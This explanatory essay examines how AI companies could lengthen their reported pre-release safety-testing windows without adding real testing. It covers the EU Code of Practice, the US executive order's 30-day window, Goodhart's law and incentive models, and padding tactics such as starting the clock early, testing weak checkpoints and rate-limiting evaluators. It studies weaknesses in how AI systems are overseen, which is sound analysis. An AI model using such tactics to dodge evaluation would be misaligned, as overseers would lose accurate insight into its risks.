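# How AI Labs Could Inflate Safety-Testing Time, and Which Measures Resist It

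## What a testing window is and how its length became a public measure

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, its staff and often some outside specialists test whether the model could cause serious harm. They might check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act against its developers' instructions. The testing window is the period before release when the model is available for this work. Journalists, regulators and testers now treat the length of that window as a sign of how careful a company is, and several official documents state a number of days for it. Outsiders like the number because they can compare it across companies. But a company can lengthen the window without adding any testing, and it has a reason to do so if it knows it is judged on the number of days.

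### From training to release

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Its developers first train a large neural network to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. They then train it further to follow instructions, use tools, work through long problems and refuse dangerous requests. They also add safeguards around it, such as filters that block certain questions or answers. During this process they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testers can work on any of them.

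Checkpoints of the same model can behave differently. One from before the safety training may answer questions that the released model refuses, and one from before the last round of capability training may fail at tasks that the released model handles easily. In 2024, outside "red teamers", people who attack a model to find its weak points, tested snapshots of GPT-4o "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity", according to OpenAI's account, quoted in miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

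In-house teams do the basic work of measuring what a model can do and then whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, presents outside assessment as a complement that can confirm a company's claims and add independence and expertise. External evaluators include METR, which tests how far models can carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior; and SecureBio, which tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Governments also have evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute regards an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe based on one. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According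 to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff have been reporting informally to the White House, an arrangement that has raised concerns about its independence.

All of this takes time, and only part of it is spent running tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter on severe risks from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It divides the work into designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analyzing the results. Debugging matters because if the test software has a fault, or the model refuses to answer, the score comes out too low and a dangerous model looks harmless. For that reason, the chapter also calls for testers to have, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

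At release the company usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and their results. Companies that sign the EU Code must also give the EU's AI Office a "model report", which a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, describes as basically a system card. The company decides which dates go in the system card, which may say how long an evaluator had access and to which checkpoint. Often it does not, and miclchen notes that many models went through outside testing for which nobody published a duration.

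### What the day count measures

A statement such as "the model had a four-week testing window" is incomplete without the events that start and end the window and the version of the model being tested. The window could start when the company begins recruiting testers, when they receive the first checkpoint, or when their software first works. It could end with the last test, the delivery of findings, release to a few selected customers, or public release. The testers could examine an early checkpoint, several checkpoints in turn, or the version that people will use.

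The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An evaluator receives a checkpoint on March 1 and spends five working days testing it. On March 15 the evaluator receives a newer checkpoint, close to the final model, and spends four working days on that. The company releases the model on March 29. It can truthfully report four weeks of pre-release access, and the evaluator can truthfully report nine working days of testing, only four of them on a checkpoint close to the released model.

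The four weeks are the nominal window: the length of the testing window in calendar days, as reported. What a reader wants to know about is effective testing, meaning the testing actually done, discounted for how poorly its results carry over to the released model. In symbols, if the evaluator does *t*ᵢ days of work on checkpoint *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how well findings on that checkpoint hold for the released model, then

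effective testing = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … 

Suppose findings on the early checkpoint are worth half as much as findings on the final model, and findings on the late checkpoint carry over fully. Effective testing is then 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 6.5 days, within a nominal window of 28 days. Padding is anything that lengthens the nominal window without adding effective testing, whether or not anyone intends it.

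The weights are the weakest part of this calculation. A company could estimate one by running the same tests on both versions and comparing the scores, but without that a reader has to guess. Days of work are also a crude unit, since ten people with good tools get more done in a day than two people without them. The distinction still matters in practice. miclchen acknowledges that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation, and that the checkpoint tested may differ meaningfully from the model on sale. Even the parties involved can count the same work differently. OpenAI put METR's testing of its o3 and o4-mini models at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks.

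### How days became the headline

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave to safety testing. Staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" to assess new models, with fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. OpenAI was about to release o3, a more capable model, and felt pressure from competitors to move quickly. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", a word City AM used in its headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

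The complaints also covered how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI had committed to a demanding misuse test in which engineers train a copy of the model further on specialized data, for instance in biology, to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that the company had done this only with older and less capable models. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then kept developing them, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

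OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. It said that no common standard required the further-training tests, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI does not dispute the number of days in either The Decoder's account or City AM's. Instead, it defends the amount of effective testing, on the grounds that automation allows more testing per day and that results from near-identical checkpoints carry over almost in full. Both claims could be true, in which case a fall from months to days would overstate the loss, but these accounts offer no support for them beyond OpenAI's own statements.

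The Financial Times had eight sources, a good number for a story of this kind, but they spoke anonymously about a company's internal practice. The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable. OpenAI wrote in that model's system card that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not say how long any of them had access. The "six months" may therefore describe a whole testing campaign, and the "days" one team's time with a model. If so, the two figures are counted from different starting events, which accounts for part of the drop between them.

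Summaries of the story tended to drop these qualifications. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reduced it to a drop from months to days, and Investing.com's summary left out the checkpoints. This is understandable, because readers need no technical background to see that days are fewer than months, whereas the complaint about checkpoints takes a paragraph to explain. Outsiders have since started tracking testing times. For example, miclchen's post, which the blogger compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, lists published access times for over a dozen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

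### The official numbers

Work on the EU Code of Practice began nine months before its publication in July 2025, so the Financial Times story cannot have started the project. Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what companies will provide to their evaluation teams, including enough time to do the work competently, given the risk in question and the novelty of the method. As an example, it says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and for most evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over a model. Twenty business days are four working weeks, or 28 calendar days if there are no holidays.

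So the figure is worded as a minimum, but it is only an example of the adequate time that signatories commit to allow. A company that allowed ten days would have to explain why, but it would not clearly have broken its commitment. The Code is voluntary, but analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, point out that companies have a strong incentive to sign it, because EU regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the AI Act, which is binding.

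Appendix 3.5 applies the same standard of adequate time to external evaluators. A company doesn't need them if its model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The standard is well worded for this field, since it ties the 20 days to the work of evaluation and not just to access, but it doesn't specify which event starts the count or which checkpoint the testers must have. The Code also lets a company reuse earlier assessments of the model that are "still appropriate". That is sensible where little has changed between checkpoints, but the company is the first to judge whether that is the case.

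AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, contains a similar figure. Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organizations. As miclchen quotes the standard, "At least 20 business days are often necessary" to get through the stages of an evaluation when "assessing substantially novel systems". This is advice from the people who do the testing, and no company has to follow it. The word "often" makes it softer than a minimum, and it covers only substantially novel systems. It carries some weight as a professional estimate of how long the job takes, though evaluators have an obvious interest in asking for more time.

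The American figure is almost the same, but it is a maximum rather than a minimum. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" them to "other trusted partners". A company that gave the government one day would be within this wording. The order also rules out any reading of this section that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

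The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, not when it is released to the public. These partners are organizations that the government and the developer choose together for early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses before attackers get the model. News reports have blurred this distinction. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, describes the period as coming before public release. If the partners had a model for six weeks before everyone else, a company could cite more than ten weeks between the government's first access and public release, even though the order provided for government access during only the first 30 days.

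The order is also narrower than the European text. It applies to "covered frontier models", a label that depends only on a model's advanced cyber capabilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. A company could therefore go through the full 30 days without the government testing for biological risks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this because the same official sets and applies the standard, and because "covered frontier model" has no public definition.

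### Bargaining over the American figure

The 30-day window came out of a negotiation. An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and according to the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21, but BGR says he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House had already invited top AI executives to the signing. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* confirms that the signed version cut the window from 90 days to 30.

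BGR's comparison of the two texts finds only two notable differences, the length of the window and which Commerce Department official the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" because of the shorter window, but complained that the order was otherwise much the same. Neither BGR nor IAPP reports any argument that the necessary tests take 14, 30 or 90 days. The final figure seems to reflect what was politically acceptable, and it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of how much testing a model needs.

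The framework was to supply the details. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, said in July that the framework would establish benchmarks and timelines. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went over the framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies, and Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

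More than 25 organizations from left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, so the largest labs knew rules that their competitors did not. The text was still secret on September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project then sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. By early November the administration had declined to produce the key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

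None of the published numbers appears to have changed. The EU Code still sets 20 business days, though its chairs recommended a regular review, for example every two years. The AI Office has meanwhile turned to who may do the testing. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. In October, the Federation of American Scientists still gave the US period as up to 30 days. About a week earlier, six companies had signed a further White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports no enforcement mechanism for the pledge and mentions no length of testing. The unpublished framework may contain a different figure, or a rule about when the 30 days start and which checkpoint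 the government receives, but only the government and the companies that saw the text can know.

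## Why a lab would be expected to pad the count

The 20 business days in the EU Code and the 30 days in the American order give AI labs a number to meet. Since the 1970s, economists and other social scientists have studied what happens to a number once people have a reason to meet it. Their work gives a general reason to expect padding, though it also shows that padding need not be dishonest.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

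In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to pick the count that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the counts that central banks had picked as targets were the worst affected. The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces the economist Charles Goodhart's first-person account of these events.

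Goodhart had made the point in a paper on Britain's difficult experience with a new monetary policy, which he presented at a conference in Sydney in 1975 and reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The rule has a good record, but it should be treated as a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, since Goodhart himself later described it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

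The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law at about the same time. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he warned that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes ...". The second claim goes further than Goodhart's. If it holds for AI, counting days could make the testing itself worse, for example if a team plans its work around the date it can report.

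Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about audits of British universities. It is catchier than Goodhart's own wording but also stronger, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. A measure that becomes a target can lose only part of its value as a guide.

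### Four ways for the count to go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to treat as one. In each, a regulator has a goal it cannot observe and acts on a proxy it can observe. Here the goal is effective testing, the proxy is the nominal window, and the regulator can be anyone who judges labs by that window, including a customer or a journalist.

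In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose windows average 20 days, and half of the variance between labs comes from causes unrelated to testing, such as a launch delayed because the pricing wasn't ready. If both parts follow bell curves, a lab with a 40-day window has on average done 30 days' worth of testing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a reader who knows how noisy the number is can discount it.

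The *extremal* variant appears when the proxy moves outside the range where anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Between 3 and 20 days, more days may well mean more tests. At 90 days, the evaluators may have run every test they know how to run, and the lab may have trained the model further, leaving them with an old checkpoint. This variant is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range doesn't reveal it.

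*Causal* failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. Labs may once have had long testing windows because their test plans were ambitious, but a regulator who requires 20 days gets the 20 days without the plans. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to someone who uses wind-speed data to place windmills and forgets that the windmills will slow the wind.

The *adversarial* variant requires another party with its own aims. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary case in colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A lab that gets credit for days of testing could likewise hand over an unfinished model early, just to start the count sooner.

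The first three variants can occur without an opponent. Even the fourth, the adversarial one, doesn't require lying, because a lab can choose whichever honest schedule produces the longest window. So a long window with little testing in it is not by itself evidence of gaming. The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one hardly resembles Goodhart's original law. The second objection matters here because launches slipped for unrelated reasons before anyone counted testing days, so such delays are not evidence that counting changed labs' behavior.

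### A lab with two ways to add days

These categories explain how the number of days can stop reflecting the amount of testing, but not how much padding to expect. The most useful tool for that is a model from the economics of incentives. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker puts effort into each task until the extra reward no longer outweighs the extra effort. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such pay expect the teacher to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

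Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time, and that sometimes there should be no reward at all. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful about details. If the job is worthless without that care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. This assumes the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. In a footnote, they also consider a worker who can manipulate the measure, which wastes some resources. The employer should then weigh that waste against the genuine work the reward encourages.

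Padding is manipulation of this kind, and a stripped-down version of the model shows what to expect from it. Let *t* be days of real testing and *p* days of padding, both counted on top of whatever the lab would do anyway. The lab gains *b* for each reported day, in public trust, sales or goodwill from officials. Its costs are *c*ₜ*t*²/2 for testing and *c*ₚ*p*²/2 for padding, with squares so that each further day costs more than the last. The lab chooses *t* and *p* to maximize

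*b*(*t* + *p*) − *c*ₜ*t*²/2 − *c*ₚ*p*²/2

At the maximum, one more day of testing or padding adds as much cost as reward. For testing, this means *b* = *c*ₜ*t*, so *t* = *b*/*c*ₜ. Likewise, *p* = *b*/*c*ₚ for padding. Padding therefore makes up *c*ₜ/(*c*ₜ + *c*ₚ) of the added days.

Real testing takes specialists, computing power and people to fix what they find, while a padded day may take little more than leaving an account open. In an invented example, testing costs four times as much as padding, with *c*ₜ = 4, *c*ₚ = 1 and *b* = 8. The lab adds 2 days of testing and 8 of padding, so 80% of the added days are padding. If the reward doubles, the lab adds 4 days of testing and 16 of padding, so padding's share stays at 80% but the amount of real testing added doubles.

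So the target does some good, even though most of what it produces is padding. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. The lab in this example has reached neither stage, but it wastes a lot of money, spending 8 on testing and 32 on padding.

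The count is also a poor way to compare labs. Suppose a second lab tests efficiently but finds padding awkward, perhaps because its staff would object, so *c*ₜ = 2 and *c*ₚ = 8. For the same reward, it adds 4 days of testing and 1 day of padding. It does twice as much extra testing as the first lab but reports half as many extra days.

### When padding takes testers' time

That version assumes that padding leaves the testers alone, which is often unrealistic. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a longer outside evaluation ties up employees who have to oversee it. If the same people would otherwise run tests, each padded day makes a day of testing more expensive. Adding a cost *ktp* to the model captures this, where *k* is how strongly the two activities get in each other's way. The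 solution becomes

*t* = *b*(*c*ₚ − *k*)/(*c*ₜ*c*ₚ − *k*²) and *p* = *b*(*c*ₜ − *k*)/(*c*ₜ*c*ₚ − *k*²)

With the first lab's numbers, this gives:

| Interference (*k*) | Change in real testing, days | Change in padding, days | Change in reported window, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | +8.0 | +10.0 |
| 0.5 | +1.1 | +7.5 | +8.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 1.5 | −2.3 | +11.4 | +9.1 |

Once *k* exceeds *c*ₚ, the reward for days leads the lab to test less than it would with no reward, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. The four labs would look similar to an outsider who saw only the last column.

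Padding can also replace testing. If a rule requires 20 days and the lab gains nothing from a 21st, the lab looks for the cheapest way to fill 20 days. With the first lab's costs and no interference, that is 4 days of testing and 16 of padding. If padding becomes half as expensive, testing falls to about 2.2 days, because each added day of padding replaces a day of testing.

Whether a crackdown on padding increases testing depends on whether the two compete for time. In the simplest version of the model, they don't. The amount of real testing is *t* = *b*/*c*ₜ, which doesn't depend on the cost of padding, so a crackdown makes the reported number more accurate but adds no testing. If testing and padding compete for a fixed number of days, raising that cost increases testing.

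### Reasons to expect little gaming

All of this scales with *b*, which may be small. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists incentives to adopt them among the things still missing. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators were still getting days rather than weeks, but companies eager to advertise long windows would be expected to give them more time. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the UK AI Security Institute their new models at all. A lab that badly wanted credit for its testing time would be unlikely to accept zero days with a well-known evaluator.

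This is the doubters' best argument, but it may be going out of date. As Charnock and colleagues observe, companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, so they presumably gain something from them. That gain could grow quickly. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staffer about to join OpenAI, argues that the "voluntary" American testing program already worked as a licensing system. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT 5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. If a lab needs permission to release a model, anything that helps it get permission is very valuable. But *What Should Be Done* adds that nobody knew what the requirements were, in which case labs could not know that days of testing would count.

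The risk of getting caught, by contrast, reduces padding without changing the amount of testing. If the lab expects to lose *f* for each padded day, through bad publicity or fines, padding falls to (*b* − *f*)/*c*ₚ. For the first lab, padding drops from 8 days to 2 when *f* = 6 and stops when *f* = 8.

In California, this risk is partly legal. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with their own safety frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes it as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to check their claims. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But according to a California Legislature analysis, legislators cut the maximum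 penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. The reported length of a padded window is also usually literally true, so a prosecutor would have to show that reporting it misled people. Officials may not want to look closely, either. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target like to show that regulated firms are meeting it, and may tolerate manipulation they have noticed.

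Employees and evaluators are probably a bigger threat to a lab that pads the count. The people who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shortened tests also complained about the checkpoints, a detail that a day count hides. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, though legislators removed contractors from them. Evaluators can publish their own dates, as METR did when it gave a different length from OpenAI's for the same tests. But METR gets its early access from the labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may fear that the lab won't invite it back.

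The last objection is that delaying a release is expensive. *What Should Be Done* argues that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If each added day delays release at a cost *d*, the lab adds (*b* − *d*)/*c*ₜ days of testing and (*b* − *d*)/*c*ₚ of padding. Both shrink, but padding stays at 80% of the total. A lab can also pad without delaying release by starting the clock earlier, while it is still training the model. With *d* = 4, the first lab then adds 1 day of testing, which delays release, and 8 of padding, which don't, so padding rises to 89% of the total. The cost of delay is a good reason to doubt that labs will hold back finished models for show, but it gives them more reason to favor padding that doesn't delay release.

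### What each side would expect to see

If labs pad the count, nominal testing windows should lengthen after the count starts to matter, and the amount of testing done in them should grow more slowly than the windows do. The extra days should mostly come at the start, when the checkpoints being tested are further from the released model. Labs' figures should tend to exceed the working days that evaluators report, and windows should lengthen most where a lab expects to publish the number.

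People who doubt that labs pad the count would expect testing windows to stay short, or to vary with how novel and risky a model is. Where windows lengthen, they would expect days of work and numbers of tests to rise roughly in proportion. They would also expect labs to often leave the length out of their system cards, since padding a window is pointless if the lab doesn't report its length.

A cluster of windows at exactly 20 business days would not show whether labs are padding, because it could come from labs that comply honestly with the EU Code or from labs that fill the time with as little effort as they can. An increase in real testing would not settle the question either, because the simplest version of the model predicts both more real testing and heavy padding. The most informative comparison would be between the same lab's windows before and after mid-2025, when the day count became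 news and entered the EU Code. It would need a record of which checkpoint the testers had and how many days they worked on it.

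## How a window can grow without more testing

A lab can lengthen its testing window without inventing dates by counting days when nobody tested, or days testers spent on a model unlike the one it released. Nearly all of these days could also have an innocent explanation. To tell padding from an ordinary messy schedule, an outsider needs testing records such as access logs, checkpoint names, numbers of trials and the dates findings arrived.

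### Starting the clock early

A lab can most easily lengthen its reported testing window by counting days before anyone can test. For example, it could date the start of outside testing from its first email to an evaluator, even though the contract, accounts and instructions came later. That preparation is real work and can be slow. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the non-disclosure agreements that its outside assessors sign, and includes contract terms that require OpenAI's written approval before the assessors publish.

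But much of the preparation can happen before the window opens. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute designs and reviews its tests and drafts its report before it connects the new model, so that it can start as soon as it has access. This kind of padding would leave a long gap between the start date that a lab reports and the evaluator's first query to the model. Debugging a test doesn't create such a gap, because it requires queries.

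A lab could also inflate its testing time by including weeks that outsiders spent giving advice. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing how the company had tried to make it dangerous through further training. They did not repeat the experiments, which OpenAI says few outsiders have the equipment to run. Their review was useful because their recommendations changed the final procedure, but a lab that reported such a review as weeks of outside testing would be overstating how much testing outsiders did.

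A lab can also start the testing window with a model too weak for testers to learn much from. It shares a checkpoint from early in the final stages of training, the testers find little that worries them, and the lab keeps training for another month. The reported window covers the whole period. An early start date alone is not evidence of padding, since evaluators often want early access and OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. It matters more whether the lab also sent later checkpoints, and how long before release. A weak checkpoint is detectable because the evaluator's results on a public benchmark will be well below those the lab advertises at launch.

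A report can easily list the length of access separately from the version tested. The Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, lists OpenAI's longest period of outside access as two to three weeks, and notes in another item that assessors received early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking. Someone who compares companies only on length of access will miss the information about versions.

### Waiting for a model, or changing it

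Testers may have nothing to do between checkpoints. If the lab leaves their accounts open while it trains the next version, both sides can truthfully describe the whole period as continuous access. Testing may also pause while the lab fixes a bug that the testers found, or while the testers work for another client. But testers may still be working on days when they send no queries. UK AISI estimates that its quickest automated tests take a few days, and that checking the results and writing them up brings the total to one to two weeks. The lab's access log would therefore understate the work, so an outsider would also need the evaluator's record of working days.

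In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies for the longest period of "continuous access" that any one outside evaluator had before release. Companies chose from bands ranging from less than a week to more than five weeks. A company that gave an evaluator 22 days of access would fall in the same band whether the evaluator worked on 3 of those days or 16. Padding the period helps a company only if the added days move it into a higher band. A 22nd day moves it from "more than two weeks" to "more than three", but the next 13 days change nothing.

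Changing the model without restarting the count is harder to judge. Suppose a lab gives testers its release candidate on May 1, replaces it on May 19 with a version that has had another round of training, and releases that version on May 22. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists three checkpoints from which the clock could start: the first, the final one, or any that is "sufficiently similar / representative" to the one in use. The first method gives 21 days and the second gives 3. The third could give either, depending on who decides what counts as similar.

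Labs have good reasons to make late changes, such as fixing problems that testers found, and many of these changes are small. *Scope of testing*, an excerpt from the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, covers tests on a near-final checkpoint and on a release version. OpenAI described the changes after the near-final checkpoint as incremental improvements to the same underlying model, mainly in following instructions and formats, and judged that its earlier results still applied. That may well be right, but a lab that had changed the model more than it realized would say the same thing, so the explanation needs support from test results on both versions.

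A dated list of checkpoints shows whether a model changed during testing. METR's log of its 2025 tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, lists a second checkpoint three days after the first. Five days later, it records a warning that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint. Without the log, readers would know only that the evaluation took two weeks.

### Spreading the same work over more days

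Low usage limits lengthen the testing window and can make the testing look more thorough. An evaluator who wants to run 3,000 prompts needs 3 days if the lab allows 1,000 a day, and 30 days if it allows 100. In practice, the evaluator will probably run out of time and run fewer prompts. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits can prevent evaluators who have only the public version of a model from getting statistically significant results. A tight limit before release would have the same effect.

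Missing tools have a similar effect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Testers who can see those probabilities can estimate directly how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer. Otherwise, they have to ask the same question many times and count the dangerous answers. A lab may withhold the probabilities because they can help an outsider work out the model's size and design, and it may limit usage because computing power is scarce before a launch. The evaluator's report would then show unusually few trials per day and wide margins of error. If later tests with better tools find much stronger capabilities, that would also suggest the earlier access was too limited.

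A lab can also report more testing time by adding up the time each team spent. Suppose one team tests for biological risks, another for hacking and a third for deception, all during the same two weeks. The lab could call this six weeks of outside testing. If the teams worked one after another, it could truthfully report a six-week testing campaign. Six team-weeks is a reasonable measure of total effort, but each risk still got two weeks, and a thorough test for biological risks reveals little about hacking. If the lab publishes each team's dates, readers can easily spot the adding, because overlapping windows can total more than the time between first access and release. The Future of Life Institute avoids the problem in its survey by asking about a single evaluator.

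### Testing after the decision

Testing done after a lab has decided to release a model lengthens the window but has less chance of affecting the release. If executives approve a release on Monday, testers work until Thursday and the model comes out on Friday, the last three days of testing count toward the total like any others. An alarming result on Wednesday could still stop the launch, but it would have to be alarming enough to make the executives reverse their decision. A week earlier, they could have considered the same result before deciding.

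A count of testing time can even include weeks after release. miclchen notes that outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although OpenAI launched it on May 13. UK AISI tests models after release for good reasons, to see how they perform in use and to have a baseline for judging new ones. Such testing inflates the count only if someone adds it to the time before release, which is simple to check because the release date is public. The date of the decision to release is usually not public, so the best available sign that testing ran past it may be a report that reached the lab too late to act on.

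### Calling a new model a minor update

A lab can present a new model as a minor update and count the previous model's testing toward the new one. For example, a lab that tested version 5 for three months and version 5.1 for only three days could include those three months in version 5.1's safety record. Calling the model a minor update can also make the new testing less thorough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest of their three levels of access might suit a minor update. At that level, testers can question the model but not look inside it, and they receive little information about how the lab made it.

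Many updates are minor, and repeating months of tests for each would waste scarce expertise. But someone usually has to test a model to find out how much it has changed. METR classed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement after testing it, and defined "incremental" partly as a gain in capability no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. In a footnote, METR concedes that definitions based on capability risk being circular, and says it will use inputs such as time and computing power in future. A lab knows those inputs before testing starts, so they are a better basis for the label.

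Signs of a mislabeled model would include a jump in benchmark scores or a large increase in training. But even an unchanged model can need new tests. UK AISI's examples of significant changes include connecting a model to web search, letting it read longer documents and letting customers train it further. In all three cases, a lab could truthfully say that the model was the same, even though users could do things with it that nobody had tested.

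### Counting effective days

These schedules are easier to compare when their days are sorted by what happened on them. An active day is one on which someone designs, debugs, runs or analyzes tests of the model. Under the formula for effective testing, each stage's effective days are its active days multiplied by the share of its findings that carry over to the released model, and the schedule's total is the sum across stages.

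Take a lab that reports a 42-day window. Six weeks contain 30 weekdays, which in this invented case divide up as follows:

| Stage | Weekdays | Active days | Carry-over share | Effective days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and setup | 6 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Early checkpoint | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Waiting for a new checkpoint | 7 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Near-final checkpoint | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Final model | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
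| Total | 30 | 17 | | 9.2 |

A second lab reports a window of 14 days but gives its testers the final model on the first morning. They work all ten weekdays and one Saturday, for a total of 11 effective days. That is about 20% more effective testing than in the first lab's window, which is three times as long.

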